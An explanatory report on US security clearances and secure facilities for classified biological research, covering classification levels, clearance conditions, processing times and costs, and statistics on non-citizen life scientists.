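# Security clearances, secure facilities and foreign scientists in classified biological research

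## What does classified work require of a scientist and a laboratory?

Classified biological research uses or produces information that the US government has formally marked for protection because its release would harm national security. The information might be intelligence about another country's weapons program, a study of gaps in American defenses against an engineered pathogen, or the results of testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. To see it, a scientist needs a security clearance, an official finding that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. The scientist also needs a facility where the government allows classified information to be handled. Clearances and approved facilities are both scarce in the life sciences, where many researchers are not US citizens and most laboratories were built for unclassified work.

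### Levels, compartments and the Energy Department's own system

The classification levels come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009; the full text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, Secret if they can expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can expect "exceptionally grave" damage. They must be able to describe the damage, and should choose the lower level when unsure between two. The order is still in force, as the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, confirmed in 2026 in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

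Material can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, and only if its subject falls under one of eight headings. Three of these fit biology well: scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of infrastructure and protective systems, and weapons of mass destruction. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear link to national security, but they may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something damaging that the separate items do not. A collection of published papers on one virus, selected and ordered by someone who knows which results matter, could therefore be classified even though each paper remains public.

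A clearance does not give a person access to everything classified at that level. Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence that concerns or comes from particular sources, methods or analytical processes, and the Director of National Intelligence runs formal systems to control who sees it. SCI is an additional restriction on some classified material, not a fourth level above Top Secret. A person needs separate approval to see it, and ODNI (2008), a directive from the Director's office, describes the personnel standards for that approval. A few senior officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, can also create special access programs, which similarly restrict exceptionally vulnerable information to a small number of people.

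Nuclear secrets fall under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material for energy. The Energy Department sets the rules for this category and grants two clearances, Q and L, which do not correspond exactly to Top Secret and Secret. According to *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), an L gives access to ordinary Secret information but only to Confidential Restricted Data. Secret Restricted Data requires a Q, which also covers everything up to Top Secret. Little of this concerns biology directly, but Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are Energy Department laboratories, so a biologist who does secret work at one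 of them would ordinarily hold a Q or an L even if the work did not involve weapon design.

### Seven conditions for one document

Under the presidential order, a biologist at a university or company may read a document marked Secret once an agency has found her eligible, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she has a need to know what is in it. The industrial security rule in the eCFR adds conditions about her employer, the room and the computer. It applies to "contractors", which here includes universities and grant holders as well as firms. Counting the steps that lead up to the eligibility decision, seven conditions must hold at once.

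1. She has a sponsor. A scientist at a contractor cannot apply for a clearance on her own. Her employer makes the request, only for its own employees and consultants, and only where a classified contract makes access essential. Employers may not stock up in advance to build what the rule calls a "cache of cleared employees".

2. Investigators have looked into her background. She fills in a national security questionnaire and gives her fingerprints; they check records and, where necessary, hold interviews. One tier of investigation serves Confidential, Secret and L access, and a higher tier serves Top Secret, SCI and Q. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work.

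3. Adjudicators have decided in her favor. They weigh the findings against national guidelines, and may approve her only if access is clearly consistent with national security. US citizenship is normally a precondition, apart from a rare permission for foreign experts called a limited access authorization. She then signs the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness.

4. She has a need to know. Someone who already has authorized possession of the document decides whether she requires it for a task on a particular classified contract or program. Being the country's leading expert on the virus in question does not settle the matter.

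5. Her employer has a facility clearance. The name misleads, because this is a finding about an organization and not about a building. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an organization cannot apply for itself either: an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats need clearances of their own. Officials must also find that no foreign owner or investor has too much power over its decisions, a problem with the name foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Federal employees skip this condition, since their employer is the government.

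6. The room is fit for the document. A facility clearance carries no authority to store anything, so the government approves the employer's safeguards separately. Secret paper goes into an approved container, a vault or a specially built storage area. For SCI the standard is higher. Under ODNI's *ICD 705 SCIFs*, people may process, store, use or even discuss it only in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF.

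7. The computer has authorization. This applies if the document is electronic, or if she wants to type up notes on it. An ordinary laboratory server will not do, and neither will a public chatbot. In March, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into any AI system that has an internet connection or links to infrastructure outside the agency's control.

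The sponsorship condition probably affects biology more than its wording suggests. Each clearance request needs a classified contract behind it, so a university that foresees an epidemic or an attack cannot get thirty virologists cleared now in case they are needed later. The presidential order makes an exception when there is an imminent threat to life. An agency head may then disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, keeping both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum. This could allow an outbreak specialist to attend a briefing, but it is not a basis for a research project.

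### A laboratory group with one thing missing

A hypothetical virology group at a medical school is led by Dr. Hale, a US citizen with a Secret clearance, which she obtained as a consultant to a defense company. A federal agency has a Secret report that a foreign laboratory has made a virus resistant to an existing vaccine. An official at the agency wants Hale's group to assess whether the claim is biologically plausible.

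Although Hale has a clearance, the official must also decide that she needs the report for this program before she can see it. Even then, he cannot send it to her office, because the medical school has no facility clearance and the defense company's clearance does not extend to the school. He can instead take her on as a consultant to the agency, which would ordinarily accept her existing clearance without a new investigation. She could then fly out and read the report in the agency's building.

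Hale now knows which mutation matters, but she cannot tell the postdoc who would run the experiment, because he has never had a background investigation. She cannot tell her doctoral student, who is a foreign citizen. She also cannot jot down the main points on the flight home, because paraphrasing classified information produces more classified information (the regulation's term is derivative classification), and her notes would need the same protection as the report.

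Suppose the agency now sponsors the medical school, the school gets its facility clearance, and the postdoc gets his own clearance. He may read the report and discuss it with Hale in an approved room, but he cannot load its sequence data onto the group's server, which holds all the group's analysis software. The analysis has to wait until the group has an authorized computer. If the report turns out to rest on an intelligence source and carries an SCI marking, it cannot be kept in the approved safe down the hall. Hale and the postdoc both need the extra approval, and both have to work on the report in a SCIF.

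The agency could try to avoid these requirements by writing a version of the report without the classified information. The presidential order encourages officials to do this where practicable, either by moving the classified part into an addendum or by preparing an unclassified product. But the unclassified version might omit the mutation, which may be the only part useful to a biologist.

### Controlled information and select agents

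A stripped version of that kind might well be controlled unclassified information, which is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone creates or holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. It is outside the classification system, not a level below Confidential, and nobody needs a clearance to read it. The protection comes through the contract. In guidance from September, ISOO (2026) listed what an agency has to spell out for its prime contractor, including access, marking, training, safeguarding and the penalties for misuse. Hale's whole group might be able to read such a document, depending on the access terms. The group's own unpublished data, stored on its own server and produced for nobody in government, is not in this category.

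The systems for classified and controlled unclassified information have been growing closer administratively. Since the start of 2026, ISOO has issued guidance on both in a single series, reasoning that both kinds of information have national security implications. The ban on entering classified material into internet-connected AI systems also covers controlled unclassified information.

Anyone in the United States who works with select agents must also register and pass a background check, which is separate from a security clearance. Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The National Academies' *The Current Policy Environment* (2017) traces the program to 1996, when Congress responded to a researcher with white supremacist ties who had tried to obtain plague bacteria from a culture collection. Congress added a list of "restricted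 persons" in 2001 and the background checks in 2002. The program regulates who may handle the agents and how, but has no rules on publishing what people learn from them. Passing the check therefore gives no access to classified information, and a scientist with a Top Secret clearance still has to pass it to work with select agents.

A high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4) keeps dangerous pathogens from getting out, while a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) protects classified information. A building can meet either standard without meeting the other.

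### Why biology differs from nuclear weapons design

Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists working on nuclear fission in the private sector voluntarily stopped publishing for fear of helping a German bomb project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*. During the war, scientific journals cooperated with a committee that restricted papers on fission. Under the later Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons became "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private researcher with no government funding.

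The people who design warheads work mostly at three national laboratories under a special clearance. *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter of a 2004 National Academies report on biotechnology and terrorism, describes them as in effect "a closed society". They give up the freedom to publish in exchange for secure jobs and a sense of serving the country, and most scientists and most of the public accept this arrangement. Secrecy is easier to maintain because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes industrial facilities. A government can therefore guard the material and the design details while the general principles stay in textbooks.

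American biology developed in universities, hospitals and companies, with money from the National Institutes of Health, the Agriculture Department, the National Science Foundation and the drug and farming industries. Its one closed community was the biological weapons program at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which ended in 1970. That program accounted for a small part of federal spending on basic life science, and its secrecy cut its scientists off from the rest of the field. The biosecurity specialist Gerald Epstein testified in 2007 that even in biodefense, little research is classified. When genetic engineering caused alarm in the 1970s, biologists adopted a voluntary moratorium, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules that became the starting point for federal ones. In biology, weapons research is also harder to separate from medical research, because the basic science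 is largely the same and many laboratories could do either.

The government cannot classify research that it neither owns, controls nor commissioned, except in the case of nuclear weapons and certain patent applications. For university research that the government funds, a 1985 directive from President Reagan (NSDD-189) makes classification the proper means of control and requires agencies to decide on it before they award the grant. A biologist on an open grant who finds something alarming is usually obliged to withhold it and contact the agency. The biologist must therefore act first, and may never have met anyone with the authority to classify anything.

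Cryptography is in some ways a closer model for biology than the bomb, since it too has civilian users and needs no rare materials. After a dispute in the 1980s, many cryptographers began informally showing papers to the National Security Agency before publication. The National Academies committee doubted that biologists could do the same. The main cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year at the time, while the American Society for Microbiology's journals alone published 6,000. Those counts are more than twenty years old, but a gap that large is unlikely to have closed. The committee also found that biologists had little experience with security agencies, and that the agencies had few working ties with biologists. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, could not classify documents itself until President Bush gave it that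 power after the attacks of September 2001.

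## How long does it take to clear a scientist, and what does it cost?

A biologist at a university or company who needs a first Top Secret clearance can expect to wait about eight months, and one who needs a Secret clearance about six and a half. DCSA presented these averages for contractors' employees to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials and contractors discuss security rules, at a meeting ISOO scheduled for September 2, 2026. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, gave the breakdown by stage. A Top Secret case took 243 days, with 20 to open it, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. A Secret case took 197 days, with 21 to open it, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate.

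The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 lists targets of 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. The council is an interagency body that runs Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. In an earlier report, the council allowed 15 days for adjudicating a Top Secret case and 10 for a Secret one, so adjudication for contractors now takes more than eight times as long as it should. Nobody can enforce these targets. A 2004 law set a 60-day standard, but Congress repealed it in 2023 and the replacement doesn't specify a number of days, according to Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, an analysis for a job board that serves cleared workers.

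### Why the published figures disagree

ClearanceJobs reported that DCSA's contractor figures for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025) were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. The 227 is an average of the fastest 90 percent of cases, a convention that dates from the 2004 law, while the 243 is an average of all cases, so the 16-day difference doesn't show that the Top Secret wait grew. Adding the slowest tenth can only raise an average, so the earlier figure would have been higher on the new basis, and the wait may have shortened. The Secret figure rose by 41 days, and the change of method could explain some or all of that.

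| What the figure covers | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 | 156 | ClearanceJobs |
| Contractors, whole process | Reported Sept 2026 | All | 243 | 197 | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, whole process | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 | 92 | Performance Accountability Council |
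| Whole government, whole process | Jan–Mar 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 | 85 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only | Apr–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 | 49 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigations only | Apr–June 2026 | All | 82 | 57 | Performance Accountability Council |

We can use the last two rows to estimate how long the slowest tenth of investigations took. If the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the slowest tenth must have averaged (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1, or about 217 days. The same calculation for Secret gives about 129 days. Rounding in the published averages could shift either result by nine or ten days.

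The table also gives separate figures for contractors and the government as a whole. In the last quarter of 2025, among the fastest 90 percent of cases in each group, contractors waited 22 days longer for Top Secret clearances and 64 days longer for Secret. A university that plans around the government-wide figure will underestimate the wait. The council does not split its headline figures by type of employer, although Jones points out that the law calls for this as far as practicable.

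Some of the most encouraging figures cover only the investigation, which is one stage of the clearance process. In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council announced the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret. Three months later it reported 90 and 51 days for the same quarter, still counting only the fastest 90 percent. The council did not explain the change, though the first figures may cover only the end of the quarter. Its targets also vary with the year and the method of counting. The documents for a single quarter give targets of 80, 60 and 45 days for a Top Secret investigation.

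About 80 percent of people start work before the final decision, after a preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. In April to June 2026 that check averaged 24 days for Top Secret and 11 days for Secret. But only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter, and the figures combine contractors with federal staff. A contractor's biologist who wants to see classified material before the final decision needs an interim clearance, which is a separate decision. Jones found no published figure for how long that takes.

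All of these numbers come from records that have been unreliable in the past. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in December 2025 that it and several inspectors general had found the timing data too unreliable for proper oversight. GAO checked 42 timing statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found that 36 were wrong. A third of the 42 were off by 20 percent or more. The sample does not represent the whole government, but the calculation error behind many of the mistakes affected 95 percent of all clearances. Because of that error, ODNI credited the Defense Department with meeting a goal for contractors that it had missed. Agencies told GAO that they had corrected the method from fiscal 2025 onward, so the figures in the table should be free of that error.

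### The backlog moved from investigators to adjudicators

DCSA conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, so the number of cases it has not finished largely determines how long applicants wait. That number fell 56 percent between January and the end of 2025, to about 117,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Investigations sped up as a result. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations took an average of 157 days in July to September 2025 and 67 days in April to June 2026.

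Cases then piled up at adjudication. In early 2025, Top Secret cases took 239 to 249 days in all, with investigation taking longer than adjudication, according to ClearanceJobs' *how long does it take to process a security clearance* (2025). By March 2026, adjudicators had a backlog of 3,000 Tier 5 cases (the investigation for Top Secret) and 9,000 Tier 3 cases (the one for Secret), according to the minutes of that month's meeting (NISPPAC, 2026). Donna McLeod, a DCSA adviser, explained that adjudicators had received many more files because so many investigations had been finished. She expected a significant improvement by the next quarter. The September averages of 126 and 117 days show little sign of improvement, though they may partly reflect progress, because finishing the oldest cases raises the average age of completed cases.

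Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the same meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably. This suggests that delay is a bigger obstacle than the risk of refusal for the typical applicant. The figure excludes scientists who never apply because they expect to be refused over foreign ties, and it is not specific to biologists.

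The number of unfinished investigations fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026 and has since started rising again. For April to June, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 121,000 cases, while its supplement gives more than 152,000. DCSA had been aiming for about 80,000 by the end of September, according to the council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*. The council attributes the rise to new requests from the military and other agencies, and to the continuous vetting introduced by the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform. Continuous vetting replaced periodic reinvestigations with automated checks of people's records for as long as they hold a clearance. Investigators have to follow up some of the results, and the number of these follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Existing clearance holders therefore compete with new applicants for investigators' time. The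 follow-up cases would account for most of the gap between the two totals if the main report leaves them out, but the council does not say whether it does.

The average time to process a contractor's Top Secret clearance fell from 305 days to 135 between 2019 and 2020, ExecutiveGov reported, but was back near 250 by early 2025. DCSA says its current plan makes it a priority to keep recent improvements permanent. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires still waiting for a clearance decision (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

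### A vetting system due in 2019

Part of the reform depends on software that the Defense Department has not finished. In 2015, breaches at the Office of Personnel Management exposed the vetting files of more than 22 million people. The next year the Defense Department began work on a replacement for the office's vetting systems, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), which it planned to have fully working in 2019. After missing that date and several later ones, it paused the program in 2024 and switched from building an entirely new system to modernizing the old ones. It now expects to finish by the end of fiscal 2027.

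In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) testified to Congress for GAO that the department spent $2.4 billion on the NBIS program through fiscal 2024, about $1.1 billion on the new system and $1.3 billion on keeping the old ones running. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion through 2031. GAO now considers the cost estimate reliable, but not the schedule, because managers have not identified which delays would hold up the whole project or analyzed the risk of delay. Program officials replied that they build software in small steps and that mapping a single critical path would misrepresent the work. GAO answered that without such a path, managers lack reliable estimates of timing. The program's history supports GAO, since at least 46 percent of NBIS-related milestones slipped between April 2025 and January 2026. The completion date for Trusted Workforce 2.0 as a whole has moved from 2026 to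 2028.

In the same testimony, Czyz said that the average Top Secret case took 206 days in early 2025, against an older goal of 114, and that the average had been rising since fiscal 2022. That average covers the fastest 90 percent of cases across the government. The comparable average for January to March 2026 is 148 days, which is 58 days shorter even without the finished system.

The software matters most for adjudication. The council wants NBIS to approve simple cases automatically, which would free adjudicators for difficult ones. An existing service that already does some of this made more than 102,000 favorable decisions for 34 agencies in 2025, saving an estimated 4.2 million days, or about 41 per case. DCSA is also using AI on parts of the background check. In June, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted an official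 who described it as making "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. The "hours" in that title cannot yet apply to whole investigations, which averaged 82 days at the Top Secret level that quarter.

### What an investigation costs

In the year beginning October 1, 2026, a standard Top Secret investigation costs $5,890 and a Secret one costs $455 (DCSA, 2025). The Defense Department buys investigation and adjudication together, for $6,240 at Top Secret and $735 at Secret. Agencies outside the department can pay $471 more for priority handling of a Top Secret case, but there is no priority service for Secret. Top Secret investigations probably cost so much more because they involve more interviews. DCSA charges $424 for a single personal-source interview ordered separately, nearly the price of a complete Secret investigation.

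DCSA had planned to raise its rates by 10 percent for the new year but kept them level after finding savings. The previous increase raised the price of a Top Secret investigation from $5,355 to $5,890, according to *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. Once someone has a clearance, continuous vetting costs another $83.40 a year, or $94.80 for the Defense Department, whose price includes adjudicating any alerts.

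DCSA bills the federal agency that orders the investigation, under an agreement between the two. The scientist does not pay. At the National Institutes of Health, the security office passes the cost on to the institutes, basing each one's share on its average DCSA charges over three years, according to NIH's *For Administrators*. If an institute started clearing many more of its scientists, its share would therefore rise gradually.

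### What the wait costs

Suppose a company hires a biologist at $120,000 a year to work only on a Top Secret project, and pays her from the day her case opens. If she waits the average 243 days, the company pays her about $80,000 in that time ($120,000 × 243 ÷ 365). That is more than 13 times what DCSA charges for the investigation, and it excludes benefits and laboratory space. If the government met its 75-day target, the company would pay her about $25,000 while she waited.

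$80,000 is close to the most an employer would lose in salary, because few would let a scientist sit idle for eight months. A university would probably put her on unclassified research in the meantime. A company might make the job conditional on the clearance and pay her nothing until it comes through, but she could accept another offer while she waits. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting process.

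For a team, the slowest cases matter more than the average. By definition, each applicant has a 90 percent chance of avoiding the slowest tenth of cases. If cases are independent, the chance that everyone avoids it is 59 percent for a team of five and about 12 percent (0.9 to the 20th power) for a team of 20. A project that needs 20 newly cleared people should therefore expect at least one very slow case, and two on average. This assumes that biologists are no more likely than other applicants to have slow cases, which nobody appears to have measured.

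The slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations took about 217 days on average, by the estimate above. Contractors also wait an average of 20 days for a case to open and 126 days for adjudication, which brings the total to 363 days. The total is rough because it combines government-wide investigation times with contractor averages, and because a case that is hard to investigate is probably also hard to adjudicate. A program manager who cannot start until all 20 people have clearances should allow at least a year. A manager who can start with the first 15 would lose much less time.

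Mistakes in the initial submission add a little more time. From April to June 2026, investigators sent back 2.9 percent of submissions because of missing fingerprints, incomplete forms or requests for the wrong level of investigation. Fixing a returned submission took an average of 12.5 days.

### Polygraphs, compartments and moves between agencies

These figures cover only the time up to the decision that a person is eligible. Some intelligence positions also require a polygraph, or lie-detector test. ClearanceJobs lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons that many candidates wait six months to a year, or longer for Top Secret, but does not say how many days the test adds. Jones says there is no published figure for how long agencies take to approve access to SCI or special access programs.

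Indirect evidence suggests that SCI approval takes a while. Besides approving the person, officials have to brief them formally on the rules, a step known as indoctrination. A Pentagon official told the March NISPPAC meeting that an Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time for indoctrination by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in contractors' lost working time. Contractors at the same meeting complained that the other military departments had made no progress for more than a year.

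Moving an existing clearance can be fast. Within the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department), DCSA takes an average of two days to accept someone it has already vetted at the same or a higher level. The council publishes no equivalent figure for the rest of the government, including for the moves that would matter most in biology, such as from an Army laboratory to the Department of Health and Human Services, or from a university with a defense contract to an Energy Department laboratory. ODNI is developing a system to let intelligence agencies see one another's vetting records, which may eventually help with some of these moves.

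Contractors told DCSA in September that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, and that they have no reliable timeline for when an alert will be resolved. The Department of Homeland Security reported taking an average of 13 days to review an alert, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Do foreign travel and collaborators make a case slower?

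Foreign ties add steps to the clearance process. DCSA charges an extra $990 when an investigation requires international coverage. When a Defense Department applicant's questionnaire or investigation reveals a foreign connection, DCSA automatically runs a further screening and charges the department $74 for it. A biologist who trained abroad and publishes with foreign colleagues seems more likely than most applicants to need international coverage, the further screening, or both.

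The time these steps add is unknown. The $990 charge presumably pays for a fair amount of work, but it is a poor guide to duration, since an investigator could wait weeks for a document that takes an hour to read. Neither the council's quarterly reports nor the contractor figures separate cases with foreign connections from the rest. ClearanceJobs says that people with clean records often move faster and complex cases take longer, but not whether a conference in Shanghai or a co-author in Tehran makes a case complex. Foreign ties may also send some cases to the slower human adjudicators, because the automated service handles only cases with no issues or low-risk issues.

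DCSA probably has the data to settle this. It has set a single price of $845 for a new type of Secret-level investigation, including international coverage, foreign-connection screening and an extra interview that some cases require. It based the price partly on how often past cases had needed the additional steps, and the same records should show how long those cases took.

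## How many life scientists in the United States are not citizens?

In 2023, 58.5 percent of postdocs in the biological and biomedical sciences in the United States (11,422 of 19,520) held temporary visas. A postdoc is a researcher who has finished a doctorate and works for a few years in a senior scientist's laboratory, usually doing experiments. These figures come from *Biological and biomedical sciences postdoctoral appointee and doctorate-holding nonfaculty researcher demographics*, published by the National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

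Established scientists are much more likely to be citizens than new graduates are. Temporary visa holders earn about a quarter of new biology doctorates, but only about 11 percent of employed people with an American doctorate in the life sciences are non-citizens. Adding these groups would not give a national total, because the surveys overlap. A postdoc with an American doctorate, for example, belongs to two of them. NCSES also does not collect the citizenship of the 8,589 biologists with doctorates who work at universities but are neither postdocs nor faculty.

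### Who counts as foreign?

Clearances ordinarily go only to citizens, so the relevant figure is the number of non-citizens. Many published statistics measure a larger or smaller group.

The foreign-born are a larger group than noncitizens, because they include people who have become citizens and can therefore get a clearance. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) counts everyone born outside the United States and its territories as foreign-born, whatever their citizenship. Among foreign-born STEM workers (those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, including health care and skilled trades) from the 30 leading countries of origin, 54 percent were US citizens in 2023. The share was about 73 percent for people born in Iran, 52 percent for China and 41 percent for India. A few were citizens from birth, including 62 percent of the STEM workers born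 in Germany, presumably in many cases because their parents were serving there in the US military.

Counts of temporary visa holders understate the number of non-citizens because they leave out permanent residents (people with green cards), who ordinarily cannot get a clearance either. NCSES's tables on postdocs and new doctorates combine permanent residents with citizens, and people who reuse the numbers easily lose the distinction. For example, *Postdoctoral Appointees* (2025), a fact sheet from FASEB, a federation of biological societies, labels 43.8 percent of science postdocs "U.S. Citizen", although that group includes permanent residents.

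About 19,100 permanent residents and 7,400 temporary residents with American doctorates in the life sciences were employed in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate*. Counting only the temporary residents would miss 72 percent of the non-citizens in this group. The share missed is probably smaller among postdocs, who have had less time to get green cards, but 58.5 percent is still a minimum for the share of biology postdocs who are ineligible for a clearance.

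### From graduate school to a permanent job

American universities had 62,357 doctoral students in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2024, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026). That brief does not divide them by citizenship, but figures for new graduates are a reasonable substitute. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status, ethnicity* shows that 2,383 of the 9,477 biology graduates in 2024 whose citizenship is known, or 25 percent, held temporary visas. If enrolled students had the same mix, about 16,000 of them would hold temporary visas.

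Visa holders earned 8.5 percent of biology doctorates in 1979. Their share has stayed between 25 and 28 percent in the years since 2004 that appear in NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field of doctorate and citizenship status*. That is well below their 2024 shares in science and engineering as a whole (38 percent) and in computer science and related fields (61 percent).

Among postdocs, however, the share holding temporary visas in 2023 was almost the same in biology as in all surveyed fields, where it was 57.9 percent. The share is higher among postdocs than among doctoral graduates partly because some postdocs come to the United States after finishing a degree abroad. Of the biology postdocs whose training is on record, 53 percent had earned their doctorates in a foreign country. American graduates may also be more likely to go into industry instead of a postdoc, which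 would raise the visa holders' share further.

In 2023, about 235,050 employed people in the United States held an American doctorate in the life sciences. About 160,150 were native-born citizens, 48,450 were naturalized citizens and 26,450 were non-citizens. Nearly a third were therefore not American citizens at birth, but only 11 percent were ineligible for a clearance because of their citizenship.

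The 11 percent figure is probably too low for the profession as a whole, because the survey covers only people with doctorates from American universities. It leaves out scientists who trained abroad and came to the United States as postdocs, including those who came years ago and stayed.

The share of non-citizens also varies by occupation. NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by occupation and citizenship status* uses the same survey but groups people by occupation. Non-citizens made up about 7 percent of college and university biology teachers and 28 percent of biochemists and biophysicists. In a typical university laboratory, then, the professor could probably apply for a clearance if someone sponsored her, but most of her postdocs could not.

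The mix also varies by field. In the table below, the percentages for new doctorates leave out people of unknown citizenship, and the two surveys define some fields slightly differently. The figures for employed people in the top row include agricultural and environmental scientists.

| Field of doctorate | New doctorates on temporary visas, 2024 | Employed holders who are non-citizens, 2023 | Employed holders who are naturalized citizens, 2023 |
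|---|---|---|---|
| All life sciences | 25% | 11% | 21% |
| Microbiology and immunology | 18% | 9% | 19% |
| Genetics | 23% | 12% | 17% |
| Biochemistry | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Bioengineering and biomedical engineering | 29% | 20% | 22% |
| Bioinformatics and computational biology | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Pharmacy and pharmaceutical sciences | 48% | 16% | 42% |

Microbiologists and immunologists, who include many of the people best able to judge a dangerous pathogen, are more likely than other life scientists to be citizens, while computational biologists are much less likely to be. The 47 percent for new doctorates is a little misleading because it includes biostatistics, where 60 percent of graduates were on visas. Without biostatistics, it would still be 39 percent. The shortage of eligible people for classified work that combines biology with AI is therefore probably worse on the computing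 side. Of the 287 people of known citizenship who earned doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2024, 190 held temporary visas.

### Biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies

The figures for companies are much cruder. NCSES's *STEM workforce and the educational attainment, citizenship status, and country or economy* (2026) groups workers into broad industries and does not list biotechnology or pharmaceuticals separately. Drug makers fall under manufacturing, where 21.5 percent of STEM workers are foreign-born and 43 percent of those are non-citizens. Multiplying the two gives a non-citizen share of about 9 percent. The same calculation gives about 12 percent for professional, scientific and technical services, which includes companies that mainly do research, and just over 2 percent for public administration.

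These rates cover whole industries, including technicians and skilled tradespeople. Half of the foreign-born STEM workers in manufacturing have no bachelor's degree, so the manufacturing rate is a poor guide to the share of non-citizens in a drug company's laboratories. The figures for people with doctorates are a better guide. Among those with doctorates in pharmacy and the pharmaceutical sciences, 16 percent are non-citizens. The 28 percent for biochemists and biophysicists may be closer to the share at a young biotechnology company, although that group also includes university postdocs. A reasonable guess is that 15 to 30 percent of doctorate-level scientists at drug and biotechnology companies are non-citizens, and more at companies that recruit heavily from abroad.

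Pharmaceutical science also has an unusually high share of naturalized citizens, at 42 percent of employed doctorate holders. A company with many foreign-born researchers could therefore have many who are eligible to apply for a clearance. Its managers would have to ask about citizenship to find out, since birthplace, accent and university are poor evidence of it.

### What the odds are for a group of five

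Suppose an agency wants to put an existing university group with five postdocs onto a classified project. If temporary visa holders were spread evenly across laboratories, about three of the five would hold temporary visas on average. The chance that none did would be 0.415⁵, or about 1 in 80, where 0.415 is the share of postdocs without temporary visas.

Some of the remaining 41.5 percent are permanent residents, so the chance that all five are citizens is lower than that. Among employed citizens and permanent residents with American life science doctorates, about 8 percent are permanent residents. If the same were true of postdocs, 38 percent of all postdocs would be citizens, and the chance that all five are citizens would fall to about 1 in 125.

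Nationality is not spread evenly across research groups. Professors recruit through former students and colleagues, and applicants like to go where they know someone, so some groups are almost entirely foreign and others almost entirely American. This clustering makes all-citizen groups more common without changing the national average. In the extreme case, where every group was either all citizens or all non-citizens, 38 percent of groups would be all citizens. The true share must be between 1 in 125 and 38 percent, and national totals cannot narrow that range because they don't show who works with whom.

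The calculation also applies only to existing groups. A manager who recruits people individually could pass over visa holders and still have up to 8,098 biology postdocs to choose from, but she would lose the advantage of a team that already works together and knows its methods.

### Visa holders at federally funded research centers

Foreign postdocs are also common at institutions that do secret work. Federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run, include the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. In 2023 these centers had 3,629 postdocs, of whom 55.4 percent held temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Field of research of postdocs at federally funded research and development centers*. The share was 46.4 percent (110 of 237) in the biological and biomedical sciences, and even in nuclear engineering it was 44.8 percent.

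In the two previous rounds of the survey, NCSES found shares of 57.2 and 51.1 percent across all fields, so 2023 was not an unusual year.

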